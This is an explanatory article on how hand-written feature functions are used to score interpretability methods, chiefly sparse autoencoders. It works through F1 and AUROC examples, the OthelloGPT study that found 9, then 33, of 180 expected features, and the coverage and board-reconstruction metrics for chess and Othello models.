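# Hand-written feature functions in the evaluation of interpretability methods: reproducibility and scale

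## What a feature function is and why researchers write it by hand

A feature function is a short rule, often a few lines of code, that takes an input to a neural network and returns whether it has a named property, such as a word starting with the letter b or a chess position having a knight on f3. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use these rules to check their own methods. Many of those methods produce a list of "features" from inside a model, each claimed to represent something meaningful. Researchers can test that claim by measuring how closely a feature matches a feature function. It is unclear how much the resulting score depends on the rule itself, and how many rules people can write.

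### What the methods find

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. The activations must contain whatever information the model has extracted from the text so far, but they are hard to interpret directly because a single neuron (one position in the list) often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this polysemanticity.

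Researchers therefore use interpretability methods to look for better units than neurons. A learned feature is a unit or direction that such a method finds in the model. It has an activation value on each input and "fires" when that value is above a threshold.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of the thousands it learns. Its training data is unlabelled, and training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. *Towards monosemanticity*, an early example from the AI company Anthropic, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

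A linear probe, by contrast, starts with a property that the researcher chooses. The researcher labels inputs for that property and fits a linear classifier to predict it from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, though, as Barez and colleagues warn, later layers of the model may never use it.

### No answer key

Researchers can check a probe's predictions against labels, but they have no such labels for the thousands of unnamed features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) points out that researchers don't know the "true" features a model uses, and that they train SAEs to find them. Doing well on the training objective doesn't show that an SAE has found these features, because it can reconstruct activations well from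 a few features that no one can interpret.

One solution is to build a setting where the correct features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, mixed from feature directions that the researchers chose. Linear probes with access to the labels reach a mean F1 score (defined below) of 0.974 out of 1 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE peaks at about 0.88. So SAEs miss things even where the right answer is known. It is harder to tell how far this result applies to real language models. Chanin (2026) writes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that for these models, the field relies on proxy metrics, indirect measures that may or may not track quality.

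Hand-written feature functions supply a partial answer key for real models. Someone who knows the subject lists properties that a competent model plausibly keeps track of, then looks for learned features that match them. But a network need not use human categories, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The review's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program in which researchers found chess concepts that do not appear in human games and that a list of human rules would have missed.

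### A score belongs to a pair

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function c(x) that returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present in an input x. This is a feature function, though a hand-written one usually returns only 0 or 1. The learned feature is a second function, f(x), which returns an activation value. An evaluation compares the two functions using a similarity measure, sim(f, c), which returns one number. The similarity is defined over every input that might come up, but researchers estimate it on a finite sample, called the probing dataset.

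The literature has no single name for c. Yan and colleagues call it a "concept", and Makelov and colleagues call it an "attribute" or "binary property". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which studies chess and Othello models, uses "board state property". *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "human-defined concept". *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) calls the property of the input a "feature" and a condition on the network's neurons a "rule", nearly the reverse of what a reader of the other papers would expect. All of these properties are feature functions.

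Several similarities are in common use. Suppose a researcher has fixed a threshold above which the learned feature counts as firing. Precision is the share of the firing cases in which the property really holds. Recall is the share of the cases with the property in which the feature fires. The two can come far apart. In an example from *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, a condition on two neurons picks out 2,900 of the 4,000 images that have some visual property, with only 31 false alarms, which gives a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 72.5%. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

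F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the learned feature activates more strongly on a random input with the property than on a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the description as the predictor and the neuron as the thing to predict. Its "precision" is therefore what other papers call recall, and vice versa. F1 is the same under both conventions.

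All of these numbers measure association. Barez and colleagues argue that a feature's activation should predict the concept and that changing it should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Comparing the activation with a feature function tests only whether it predicts the concept.

### The same feature at 0.67 and at 0.86

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs have some property, and a learned feature fires on 80 inputs, 60 of which have the property. The feature's precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

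Suppose the researcher now narrows the property so that it holds only in those 60 inputs, perhaps by changing the rule from "a word for an animal" to "a word for a pet". The model and the feature haven't changed. The feature still fires on the same 80 inputs, so precision stays at 0.75, but recall rises to 60/60 and F1 to 0.86.

F1 is still a reasonable measure, because the narrower rule better describes what the feature responds to and should score higher. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether metrics penalise worse labels. They took neurons with known correct labels and either deleted half of the positive labels at random or added as many false ones. A sound metric should drop in both cases. F1 dropped for 94% of neurons after the deletions and for nearly all of them after the additions, which was enough to pass. AUROC, with the activation used to rank the inputs, dropped for only 53%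 of neurons after the deletions, because when a property is rare, a few mislabelled inputs have little effect among thousands of ordinary negatives.

F1 is a fair measure of how well a feature and a rule match, but not of the quality of the feature alone or of the SAE that produced it. A low score has at least three possible causes: the SAE missed a concept that the model represents, the model never represented the concept, or the rule groups cases differently from the model. Chanin gives an example of the third cause. "Is the letter L" may correspond to two separate features, one for capital L and one for lowercase. If each covers half of the cases and never fires on anything else, each gets an F1 of 0.67 against the broader rule, the same score as the sloppy feature above.

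A high score can be just as uninformative. If the researcher redefines the property as "whatever makes this feature fire", F1 is 1 by construction. Makelov and colleagues note this in passing and add that a useful property must also be simple, which is harder to formalise. This literature has no formula for how simple the property must be, so the person who writes the rule has to judge.

The score depends on the feature function and on other choices, including the inputs, the cases left out, the threshold for firing and the way of averaging over many rules. Together, these make up the specification. Thresholds, for example, vary between papers. Makelov and colleagues count a feature as active whenever its value is above zero, whereas Yan and colleagues, in their simulations, count the top 5% of values as active.

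The choice of inputs matters as much. In the example with 1,000 inputs and the original, broader rule, the researcher might balance the sample by keeping all 100 positive cases and a random 100 of the 900 negative ones. About two of the 20 false alarms would remain, and F1 would rise from 0.67 to about 0.74. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a related problem with its own test samples, which held a fixed number of tokens from each group and so favoured broad rules. For features tied to letters of the alphabet, the paper computes F1 on the whole test vocabulary instead.

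### Why write the rule by hand

Researchers can also get labels by paying people to judge inputs, using an already annotated dataset, or having a language model write and apply the descriptions. A rule in code has some clear advantages over these methods.

A hand-written feature function gives exact labels. Two people who run "starts with b" on the same list of words get the same answer, whereas two people who judge whether a passage is "about conflict" may disagree. The rule may still capture the intended idea poorly, but because it is written down, a critic can find the fault and propose a better rule.

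Scoring the same learned feature on the same inputs against the same specification gives exactly the same score every time. Scores from current benchmarks often vary between runs. Chanin ran each evaluation in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, five times on one unchanged SAE, varying only the random seed. Scores from probes fitted to 113 labelled datasets varied by about 0.2% of their mean. Scores from targeted probe perturbation, which deletes a few learned features and measures how selectively this damages a probe, varied by 23% at one setting. The mean score at that setting was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Both evaluations start from fixed labels, so labels are not the only source of noise. Computing a plain F1 score against a written rule avoids the other sources because it requires no fitting and, on a fixed set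 of inputs, no sampling.

Human judgement is expensive, so studies with paid raters commonly show them only the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly. Such a study can estimate the neuron's precision but not how often it misses the feature. A feature function can label every input at little expense, including those on which the neuron fires weakly or not at all, so researchers can also count the misses.

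Estimating an AUROC accurately takes many inputs when the property is rare. Yan and colleagues derive a bound on the estimate's error that depends on how often the property occurs. To guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 8,200 inputs when the property holds in one case in ten, and about 740,000 when it holds in one in a thousand. The bound is a worst case, so smaller samples will often be enough. Still, few budgets would cover several hundred thousand human judgements, whereas a short program can label that many inputs quickly.

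The last advantage is that the researcher names the target in advance. A list of rules written beforehand can show that a feature is missing, because the researcher may find that nothing in the SAE matches a given rule. A description written after looking at a feature's strongest examples can be wrong about that feature, but it can't show that another one is missing. The advantage is lost if the researcher changes the rules after seeing the results. Someone who sees a score of 0.67, narrows the rule and reports 0.86 is again describing whatever the method happened to find.

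### Two costs

Because a hand-written rule is exact, its scores depend on its specification. Anyone who has the full specification can reproduce a score, but the score gives little indication of what a slightly different rule would have produced. The wider field has the same weakness. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* cites work from 2022 in which methods that start from human concepts gave conflicting explanations of the same model output, depending on which dataset supplied the concepts. Barez and colleagues add that papers often underreport reproducibility. How far scores move under reasonable changes to a rule has to be measured, and it may well differ from one task to the next.

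Hand-written feature functions also take human effort. Each task needs its own rules, written by someone who knows the task, and a detector for knights can't be reused on legal contracts. Typing the code is a small part of the work. Makelov and colleagues require their chosen attributes to capture everything in the input that matters for the task, and they call checking this a non-trivial prerequisite. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls identifying features in general "a painstaking, artisanal effort". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks for ways to validate explanations without depending on researcher intuition, but a hand-written feature function is that intuition written as code. The number of features to check also keeps growing. Anthropic's early SAE had a few thousand features for one layer of a small model, while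 the SAE that Chanin reran has about 65,000 for one layer of a model with roughly two billion parameters.

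## An Othello test in which autoencoders found 9, then 33, of 180 expected features

Feature functions are easy to write by hand for board games because the rules determine what is on every square after every move. One short program can label a whole board. In 2024 Robert Huben and colleagues used this kind of labeling to test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a small model that plays Othello. Linear probes could read 180 properties of the board from the model's activations. The SAE had a matching feature for only 9 of them, and a later version had one for 33. Researchers have since trained much larger SAEs, but the study is still a clear example of a score that depends on which properties the feature functions cover.

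### A model trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other on an 8×8 board. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. Discs stay on the board once placed, but their colour can change many times.

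In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the model had to predict the next one. It received no information about the rules, or even that there was a board. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without games that started with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

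A model that predicts legal moves this well probably represents the board internally. Li and colleagues used probes to look for that representation. The labels were easy to produce because a program can replay the moves and return the contents of any square, but the researchers still had to decide how the program should describe a square.

### Black and white, or own and enemy

Li and colleagues labelled each square in the obvious way, as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes trained on these labels never fell below 20%, compared with 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, got down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

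Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. Their rule labels each square by whether it holds a disc of the player whose turn it is, a disc of the opponent, or no disc. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% with black/white labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same gap in accuracy in a model they trained themselves. Accuracy was about 75% at every layer for their black/white probes, but rose from 91% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three for their own/enemy probes.

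The reason is that OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Converting "own" and "enemy" into black and white requires only knowing whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't do it. A disc is black if it is an "own" disc on black's turn or an "enemy" disc on white's turn. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum of "own" and "black's turn" can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, which would explain why the nonlinear probes succeeded with the black/white labels.

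The effect appears in other networks too. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a smaller model on a 6×6 board and got 98.0% accuracy with own/enemy labels, compared with 75.5% with black/white. Karvonen and colleagues cite the same pattern in chess models and adopted relative colours for their own test suite because of these findings.

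Even the 75% is weak evidence, because a baseline that ignores flips does better. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how accurately the board can be guessed from which player placed each disc, without turning any over. This baseline is right 80% of the time, while the black/white probe scores 74% in the same comparison, so the probe's accuracy gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. With own/enemy labels, the baseline scores 81% and the probe 99%. Someone who had tried only linear probes with black/white labels might reasonably have concluded that OthelloGPT had no model of the board.

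The better vocabulary still leaves a choice about how to determine whose turn it is. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, describe the labels in terms of odd and even moves, with black to play on odd ones. But a player with no legal move forfeits the turn, and the move list doesn't mark this. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, therefore replay each game to find out who is to move. After a single forfeit, the two rules give opposite labels for every disc on the board.

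### Nine matches

By 2024, there was a good list of features to look for in OthelloGPT. Huben and colleagues wrote 192 feature functions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and the three states empty, own and enemy. They trained their own copy of the model on 640,000 games and fitted linear probes to its sixth layer. For 180 of the functions, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. The other 12 all concerned the four centre squares, which are never empty. With those 12 dropped, a low score could not be explained by the model failing to represent the property.

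The SAE had 1,024 features, of which about 122 were active at a time. The team tested how well each feature alone predicted the output of one of the functions. Nine features passed the same AUROC threshold of 0.9, and each detected that a particular square was empty. The best feature for identifying a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86 and applied to a corner square. Away from the corners, the best had 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have given a higher count. Huben called the threshold semi-arbitrary.

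It makes sense that the matches were for empty squares. A square stays occupied once it has been played, so "A4 is empty" means the same as "A4 is not in the list of moves". Nanda and colleagues found that after the first set of attention heads (the components that copy information between positions in the sequence), their probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. To compute who owns a disc, the model must also account for every flip since the disc was placed. The exception is corner discs, which can't be flipped and so always belong to whoever played them.

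Huben then repeated the SAE training ten times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The matches kept appearing in the same places, mostly on the squares around the centre and in the corners. This rules out an unlucky seed as the cause of the low count, but all ten runs could have shared a fault, and readers soon suggested several.

### From 9 to 33

One possible reason for the low count was the choice of layer. Hazineh and colleagues had edited their model's internal representation of the board and found that the edits changed its predictions mainly in the middle layers. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, even though probes were most accurate there. Huben had used the sixth layer, which is late in the network. When Huben trained SAEs on earlier layers, those on the third layer found up to 30 matches.

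Another possible cause was the SAE's design, which used the same weights to encode and decode activations. Using separate weights raised the number of matches slightly further, and Huben revised the headline figure to 33 of 180. The missing features still followed a pattern. In the run with 30 matches, only one match was in the ring of 20 squares one step in from the edge.

The quality of the model was also in doubt. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, several hundred times the rate of the original OthelloGPT, and its probes had an error rate of 10%, compared with 0.5% for Hazineh and colleagues. But another group, including Andy Arditi, had trained SAEs of various sizes on the sixth layer of the original model and reported very similar results, so a badly trained model is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. That group did not write up its work, so there are no figures to compare.

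Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) later ran SAEs on their own OthelloGPT in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also with ten seeds. Features for corners and edges stood out in the first layer, and features for central squares stood out in the second and fourth. They accepted any feature with an AUROC above 0.7 and then took the top 50, so their results can't be converted into a count out of 180.

The list of functions stayed the same, but the number of features found rose sharply, from 9 to 33, because of the choice of layer and one detail of the SAE's design. Labelling discs as black or white could also have changed the percentage. Most of the functions for a disc's colour would probably then have failed the probe test, leaving little more than the 60 functions for empty squares. The same nine features would have been about 15% of the total instead of 5%.

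### What the list could not credit

Some features that failed the test still seemed meaningful. Huben looked at a few whose directions were similar to a probe's but which were poor at classifying any single square. One fired most strongly on boards where F2 through F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 through E6 were all white.

The list had no function for a row of five discs, so this feature could only score as a detector of one of its squares. Suppose it fires exactly when all five discs are white, which happens in a fifth of the positions where F4 is white. It then never fires when F4 isn't white, but it misses four-fifths of the positions where F4 is white, so its AUROC for "F4 is white" is only 0.6. To pass the threshold, it would have to fire in four-fifths of those positions. The list also had no function for "white", only for "own" and "enemy". A function for the whole row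 would be easy to write, but only after the pattern was known, and Huben found it by looking at the boards that activated the feature most strongly.

Huben came across the opposite mistake with a second set of functions, which returned whether a move to a given square was legal. These were natural candidates because OthelloGPT's task is to predict legal moves, and several features matched them fairly well. On inspection, some of those features were detecting empty squares. A legal move always goes to an empty square, and for some squares, a move there is usually legal when the square is empty.

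The effect can be large. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a square is empty in 300 of 1,000 positions and a legal move in 200 of those. A feature that fires whenever the square is empty fires in all 200 legal cases and in only 100 of the other 800. Its AUROC as a detector of legal moves is 0.94, although it carries no information about legality beyond emptiness. On just the 300 positions where the square is empty, it fires every time, so its AUROC drops to 0.5.

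Sometimes the feature function itself is wrong. Du and colleagues investigated whether OthelloGPT represents stability, meaning that a disc can't be flipped for the rest of the game. The rule they give counts as stable any corner disc and any edge disc next to a stable disc of either colour. Suppose black holds the corner A1, white holds B1 and C1 is empty. The rule marks B1 as stable, yet black can flip it by playing C1. Their stability features varied between seeds, and they warn that these may be a mixture of simpler features for edges and corners. The missing colour condition makes that more likely.

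### Who picks the ontology

The main objection to the study came from Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher. Bloom argued that researchers don't get to pick a model's ontology, the set of categories into which it divides its world. SAEs are attractive because they can find categories nobody expected. A probe can read "F4 is an enemy disc" from the activations, but that doesn't mean an SAE should have a feature for it. To expect one, a researcher would need to know a good deal about how OthelloGPT computes its moves, and at the time nobody did. Bloom would have expected features for legal moves and was unsure about the rest.

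Bloom also argued that the training penalty on active features might keep an SAE from learning features for single squares, even if the model uses them. Suppose a property A always occurs together with either B or C. Separate features for A, B and C would mean two active features each time, whereas one feature for "A and B" and another for "A and C" would mean only one. The SAE then has no feature for A, although the two combined features still contain the information. The row of five white discs looks like an example. Bloom drew the testable prediction that combinations of SAE features should classify the board well even where single features do not.

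Huben agreed that nobody gets to choose the ontology, but said this made the result interesting. Perhaps OthelloGPT contains both a description of the board that people can understand and an alien one, and the SAE finds many interpretable features but misses the first description. If that can happen in a toy model, it could happen in a far more capable AI system that people need to understand. Huben meant the study as a single counterexample, to show that an SAE can find interpretable features in a model without finding the human-readable ontology the model also has. Huben softened the wording of the study's main claims after Bloom called them overstated.

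The result holds up as a counterexample, since a counterexample needs only one model in which probes find the categories and an SAE does not. The model also uses the own/enemy categories to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues added probe directions to its activations to flip a disc in its internal board, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. An SAE with no features for these directions therefore leaves out something that matters to the model's behaviour, at least at the level of single features.

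The idea that the model holds two ontologies side by side is harder to defend. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the probe directions for each square from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance. The model seems to have only one linear representation of the board, so the SAE more likely divided the same information into different features than found a separate, unfamiliar representation.

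Bloom is right about the limits of the count. The probes had established that the model represented the 180 properties, so where a match is missing, the SAE either lost the information or stored it in features that cover several squares at once. A count of 9 out of 180 is compatible with either explanation. Later results favour Bloom's prediction, though they come from much bigger SAEs. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 features, on the original OthelloGPT. When they reconstructed the board from many features together, the F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Most of the board can be recovered from the best of these SAEs, but there may still be no single feature that gives the state of a particular square.

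## Scoring sparse autoencoders with chess and Othello rules

Bloom had predicted that groups of SAE features would describe an Othello board well even where no single feature matched a square. The same year, Karvonen and colleagues introduced separate scores for single features and for groups. Coverage measures how closely the best single feature matches each property of a board. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board a researcher can rebuild from all the features together. Their best chess SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction, so the same approach can look mediocre or good depending on the score. Researchers were still using this test suite in November 2026.

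### About 900 rules for chess

The study used two language models, the original OthelloGPT and ChessGPT, each with eight layers and 512 activations per layer. ChessGPT was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. It takes a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Neither model's input includes the board position, yet 99.8% of ChessGPT's moves are legal.

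Karvonen and colleagues call their feature functions board state properties, and each returns 1 or 0 for a given board. Each function in the larger set tests whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square. Chess has six kinds of piece in two colours, which gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 functions. Othello has two kinds of disc, own and enemy, which gives 8 × 8 × 2 = 128. For chess, the team took activations only from the point just before white moves. The scores exclude empty squares and chess pieces that are still on their starting squares.

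The other set has 14 concepts from chess strategy. Twelve of them need one function each. These include whether the player to move is in check, still has the right to castle, or has a fork (an attack on several pieces at once), and whether there is a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing its own king). The other two concepts are whether the opponent threatens a square and whether the player can legally move there, and each needs a function for every one of the 64 squares. That makes 140 strategy functions, and 908 functions for chess altogether. The team wrote no strategy functions for OthelloGPT because it learned from random legal moves.

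Karvonen and colleagues chose the strategy concepts from their own knowledge of chess and from a 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues, which looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. Some of these rules take more judgement to write than others. There is only one sensible way to check for a black pawn on d5, but the paper's description of a fork refers to the opponent's "major pieces", which in ordinary chess usage means queens and rooks. The programmer's reading of that phrase determines whether a knight that attacks a king and a bishop at once counts as a fork.

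### Coverage

F1 scores require a firing threshold. Let fᵢ(x) be the activation of feature i on input x, and let mᵢ be the highest activation of that feature in a large sample. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the feature counts as firing when its activation is above that fraction of its maximum:

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t × mᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Each combination of feature and threshold is now a yes/no classifier, and it has an F1 score for each property. Coverage takes the best F1 score for each property and averages these over the whole set of properties G:

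coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ (over each g in G) of max (over t and i) of F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; g)

Here |G| is the number of properties. Karvonen and colleagues try ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9, and the best is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has some feature that detects it perfectly.

Consider a made-up example with 1,000 positions, three properties and two learned features. Feature A fires in 300 positions, all of which have a white knight on f3 and a white pawn on e4. Feature B fires in 80 positions, 60 of which have a black bishop on g4. When the threshold is raised to 0.2, A still fires in 240 of its positions, and B fires only in the 60 with the bishop on g4.

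| Property | Positions with the property | Best feature | F1 at t = 0 | F1 at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White knight on f3 | 400 | A | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| White pawn on e4 | 500 | A | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Black bishop on g4 | 100 | B | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Feature A is the best match for two properties, which the formula allows. The formula also uses the best threshold for each property separately, so coverage is the average of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.75, or 0.79. But the paper's text describes trying each threshold and keeping the best coverage score, which suggests one threshold for all properties, and Cao and colleagues write the formula with a shared threshold. In the example, the best shared threshold is t = 0, which gives a coverage of 0.76.

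### Board reconstruction

Feature A never fires without a knight on f3, but its coverage for that property is only 0.86 because it also requires a pawn on e4. Coverage therefore penalises features that respond to combinations of pieces. In a blog post about the study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Adam Karvonen suggests a reason not to penalise them, which is that a chess model might store meaningful patterns rather than individual squares. Chess experts seem to do this, since they are very good at remembering realistic positions but not random arrangements of pieces.

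Board reconstruction therefore requires features to be precise but not complete. Using 1,000 training games, the researchers look at the positions where each feature fires. If a property holds in at least 95% of them, they label the feature with that property. A feature can have several labels or none. They then move to 1,000 test games and predict that a property is present whenever at least one feature with that label fires:

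P_g(x) = 1 if φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 for any feature i labelled with g, and 0 otherwise

The predictions for all the properties make up a predicted board. The researchers compare it with the real board b(x), compute an F1 score for that position, and average over the set of test positions D:

reconstruction = (1/|D|) × Σ (over each x in D) of max (over t) of F1(P(x) ; b(x))

Karvonen's post illustrates the labelling step with feature 172. Whenever this feature is active, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3, so it gets that label even at a threshold of 0. The chance of a black bishop on g4 is only 79% at that threshold, which is too low for a label. With the threshold at half of the feature's maximum activation, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%, and the feature gets both labels. A reader suggested that the feature might respond to a particular chess opening in which both pieces stand on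 those squares, but that would not change its score.

Karvonen calls the 95% cut-off arbitrary. At the original threshold, feature B in the worked example has a precision of 75%, so it gets no label and the reconstructed board never has a bishop on g4. A cut-off of 70% would add the bishop but also cause some false alarms.

### Why a low coverage can go with a high reconstruction

Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 400 positions, and an SAE has four features for it. Each fires in a different 100 of those positions and nowhere else, perhaps because each also requires a different arrangement of pawns. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 score for the knight is only 0.4. But all four get the label "white knight on f3", and together they fire in all 400 positions, so the knight is correct in every reconstructed board.

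In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found many features that are precise for a configuration of several pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Huben's count of 33 out of 180 had the same bias as coverage, since it required a single feature to classify a square by itself.

Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For whether the player to move can give check, the best coverage was 0.54 and the best reconstruction was 0.27. One feature tracked the property moderately well, but few features reached the 95% precision needed for a label.

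### Results from over 1,000 autoencoders

The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, all on activations from the sixth layer. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 features and differed in training method and in how strongly training penalised active features. Scoring one SAE took less than five minutes of computing time.

They also trained SAEs on copies of the two models with random weights, and fitted linear probes to the trained models. For the functions about pieces on squares, the best scores were:

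| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from hundreds of SAEs, so a typical SAE did worse. The coverage and reconstruction figures for a game may come from different SAEs.

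The random-weight scores show that most of what SAEs find here comes from what the model learned in training, not just from having thousands of features to choose from. However, even a feature that carries no information can raise coverage above zero. A feature that fires on every input has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share p of inputs that have the property, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). That is close to zero for a black queen on h7 but 0.4 for a property that holds a quarter of the time. A given Othello square holds an own disc much more often than a given chess square holds a particular piece, which probably helps explain Othello's higher random-weight score.

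Measured against the probes, the best SAEs recover most of the Othello board and somewhat less of the chess board. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't capture everything the model represents. The comparison is uneven because only the probes are trained on labels. The reconstruction scores also understate the information in the SAE's features if some of it is spread across features that never reach 95% precision.

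Results for the strategy functions varied more widely. Reconstruction was 1.00 for check and 0.92 for whether an en passant capture (a rare pawn capture that is legal for only one move) was available, but only 0.20 for pins and 0.13 for forks. The probes also did badly on pins and forks, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.68, so ChessGPT may not represent these concepts linearly, or at all. Six of the 15 groups of properties that the team compared this way had a probe score below 0.95. Huben had dropped the functions that probes couldn't read, but Karvonen and colleagues kept theirs in the strategy average, so that average reflects the limits of the model as well as those of the SAE.

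### Perfect detectors of a plus sign

The result for check looks like the suite's clearest success. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features, all from one of the released SAEs, that counted as perfect classifiers of whether the player to move was in check. Many fired only for some checks, such as those given by a knight, but they never fired when there was no check.

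Chess transcripts mark a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant because a reader can work out from the moves that the king is in check. Kutasov and Steinberg deleted only this sign from the transcript. The king was still in check, so the feature function still returned 1, but the 30 features almost never fired.

ChessGPT itself can detect check without the plus sign. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut transcripts off just before the sign, the model predicted it about 97% of the time. After they deleted the sign, the model still made a legal move about 60% of the time, down from nearly 100%. It must have kept some information about the check that these features did not carry. Raising the features' activations made the model much more likely to move the king, so they do affect its behaviour. This was a five-day project, and Kutasov and Steinberg warn of possible bugs,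 but the experiment is simple and the effect is large.

In ordinary games, "the king is in check" and "the last move has a plus sign" are true in exactly the same positions, so no score computed on those games could distinguish them. The researchers could separate the two only by making transcripts that real games never produce. The legal-move functions in Huben's study had a similar problem with empty squares.

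### What earlier scores missed

Before this study, researchers mostly compared SAEs with two numbers that need no feature functions. L0 is the average number of features that are active on an input, and lower values mean a sparser description. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts after a researcher replaces its activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

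The three H terms are the model's prediction error with the SAE's reconstruction, with the activations set to zero, and with the original activations. A value of 1 means that using the reconstruction did not increase the error, and 0 means that it increased the error as much as setting the activations to zero.

SAEs with 4,096 features did as well as SAEs with 8,192 by these measures, but the larger ones did better on coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the larger SAEs to do better there because they have more capacity, and took the result as evidence that their scores detect real improvements. That is reasonable, but part of the gain in coverage could come from the formula. Coverage uses the best feature for each property, and the best of 8,192 candidates will tend to score slightly higher than the best of 4,096 even if the features are no better on average.

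The scores also helped to compare training methods. The usual penalty adds up the activation values, which encourages an SAE to shrink them as well as to use fewer features. Karvonen and colleagues proposed p-annealing, which raises each activation to a power p in the penalty and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. Another design, the gated SAE, uses separate computations for whether a feature fires and how strongly, and needs 50% more computation. Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered in chess than standard SAEs trained with p-annealing, but similar coverage. The same paper introduced both p-annealing and the scores that favour it, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

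The old and new scores broadly agreed. Coverage and reconstruction were highest for SAEs that reproduced the activations well with few active features. When the researchers inspected features by hand, those SAEs also had the ones that made the most sense.

### The limits the authors give

Karvonen and colleagues say that their metrics depend on researchers' preconceptions. They chose the properties, and their list may leave out concepts the model uses, just as Huben's list had no function for a row of discs.

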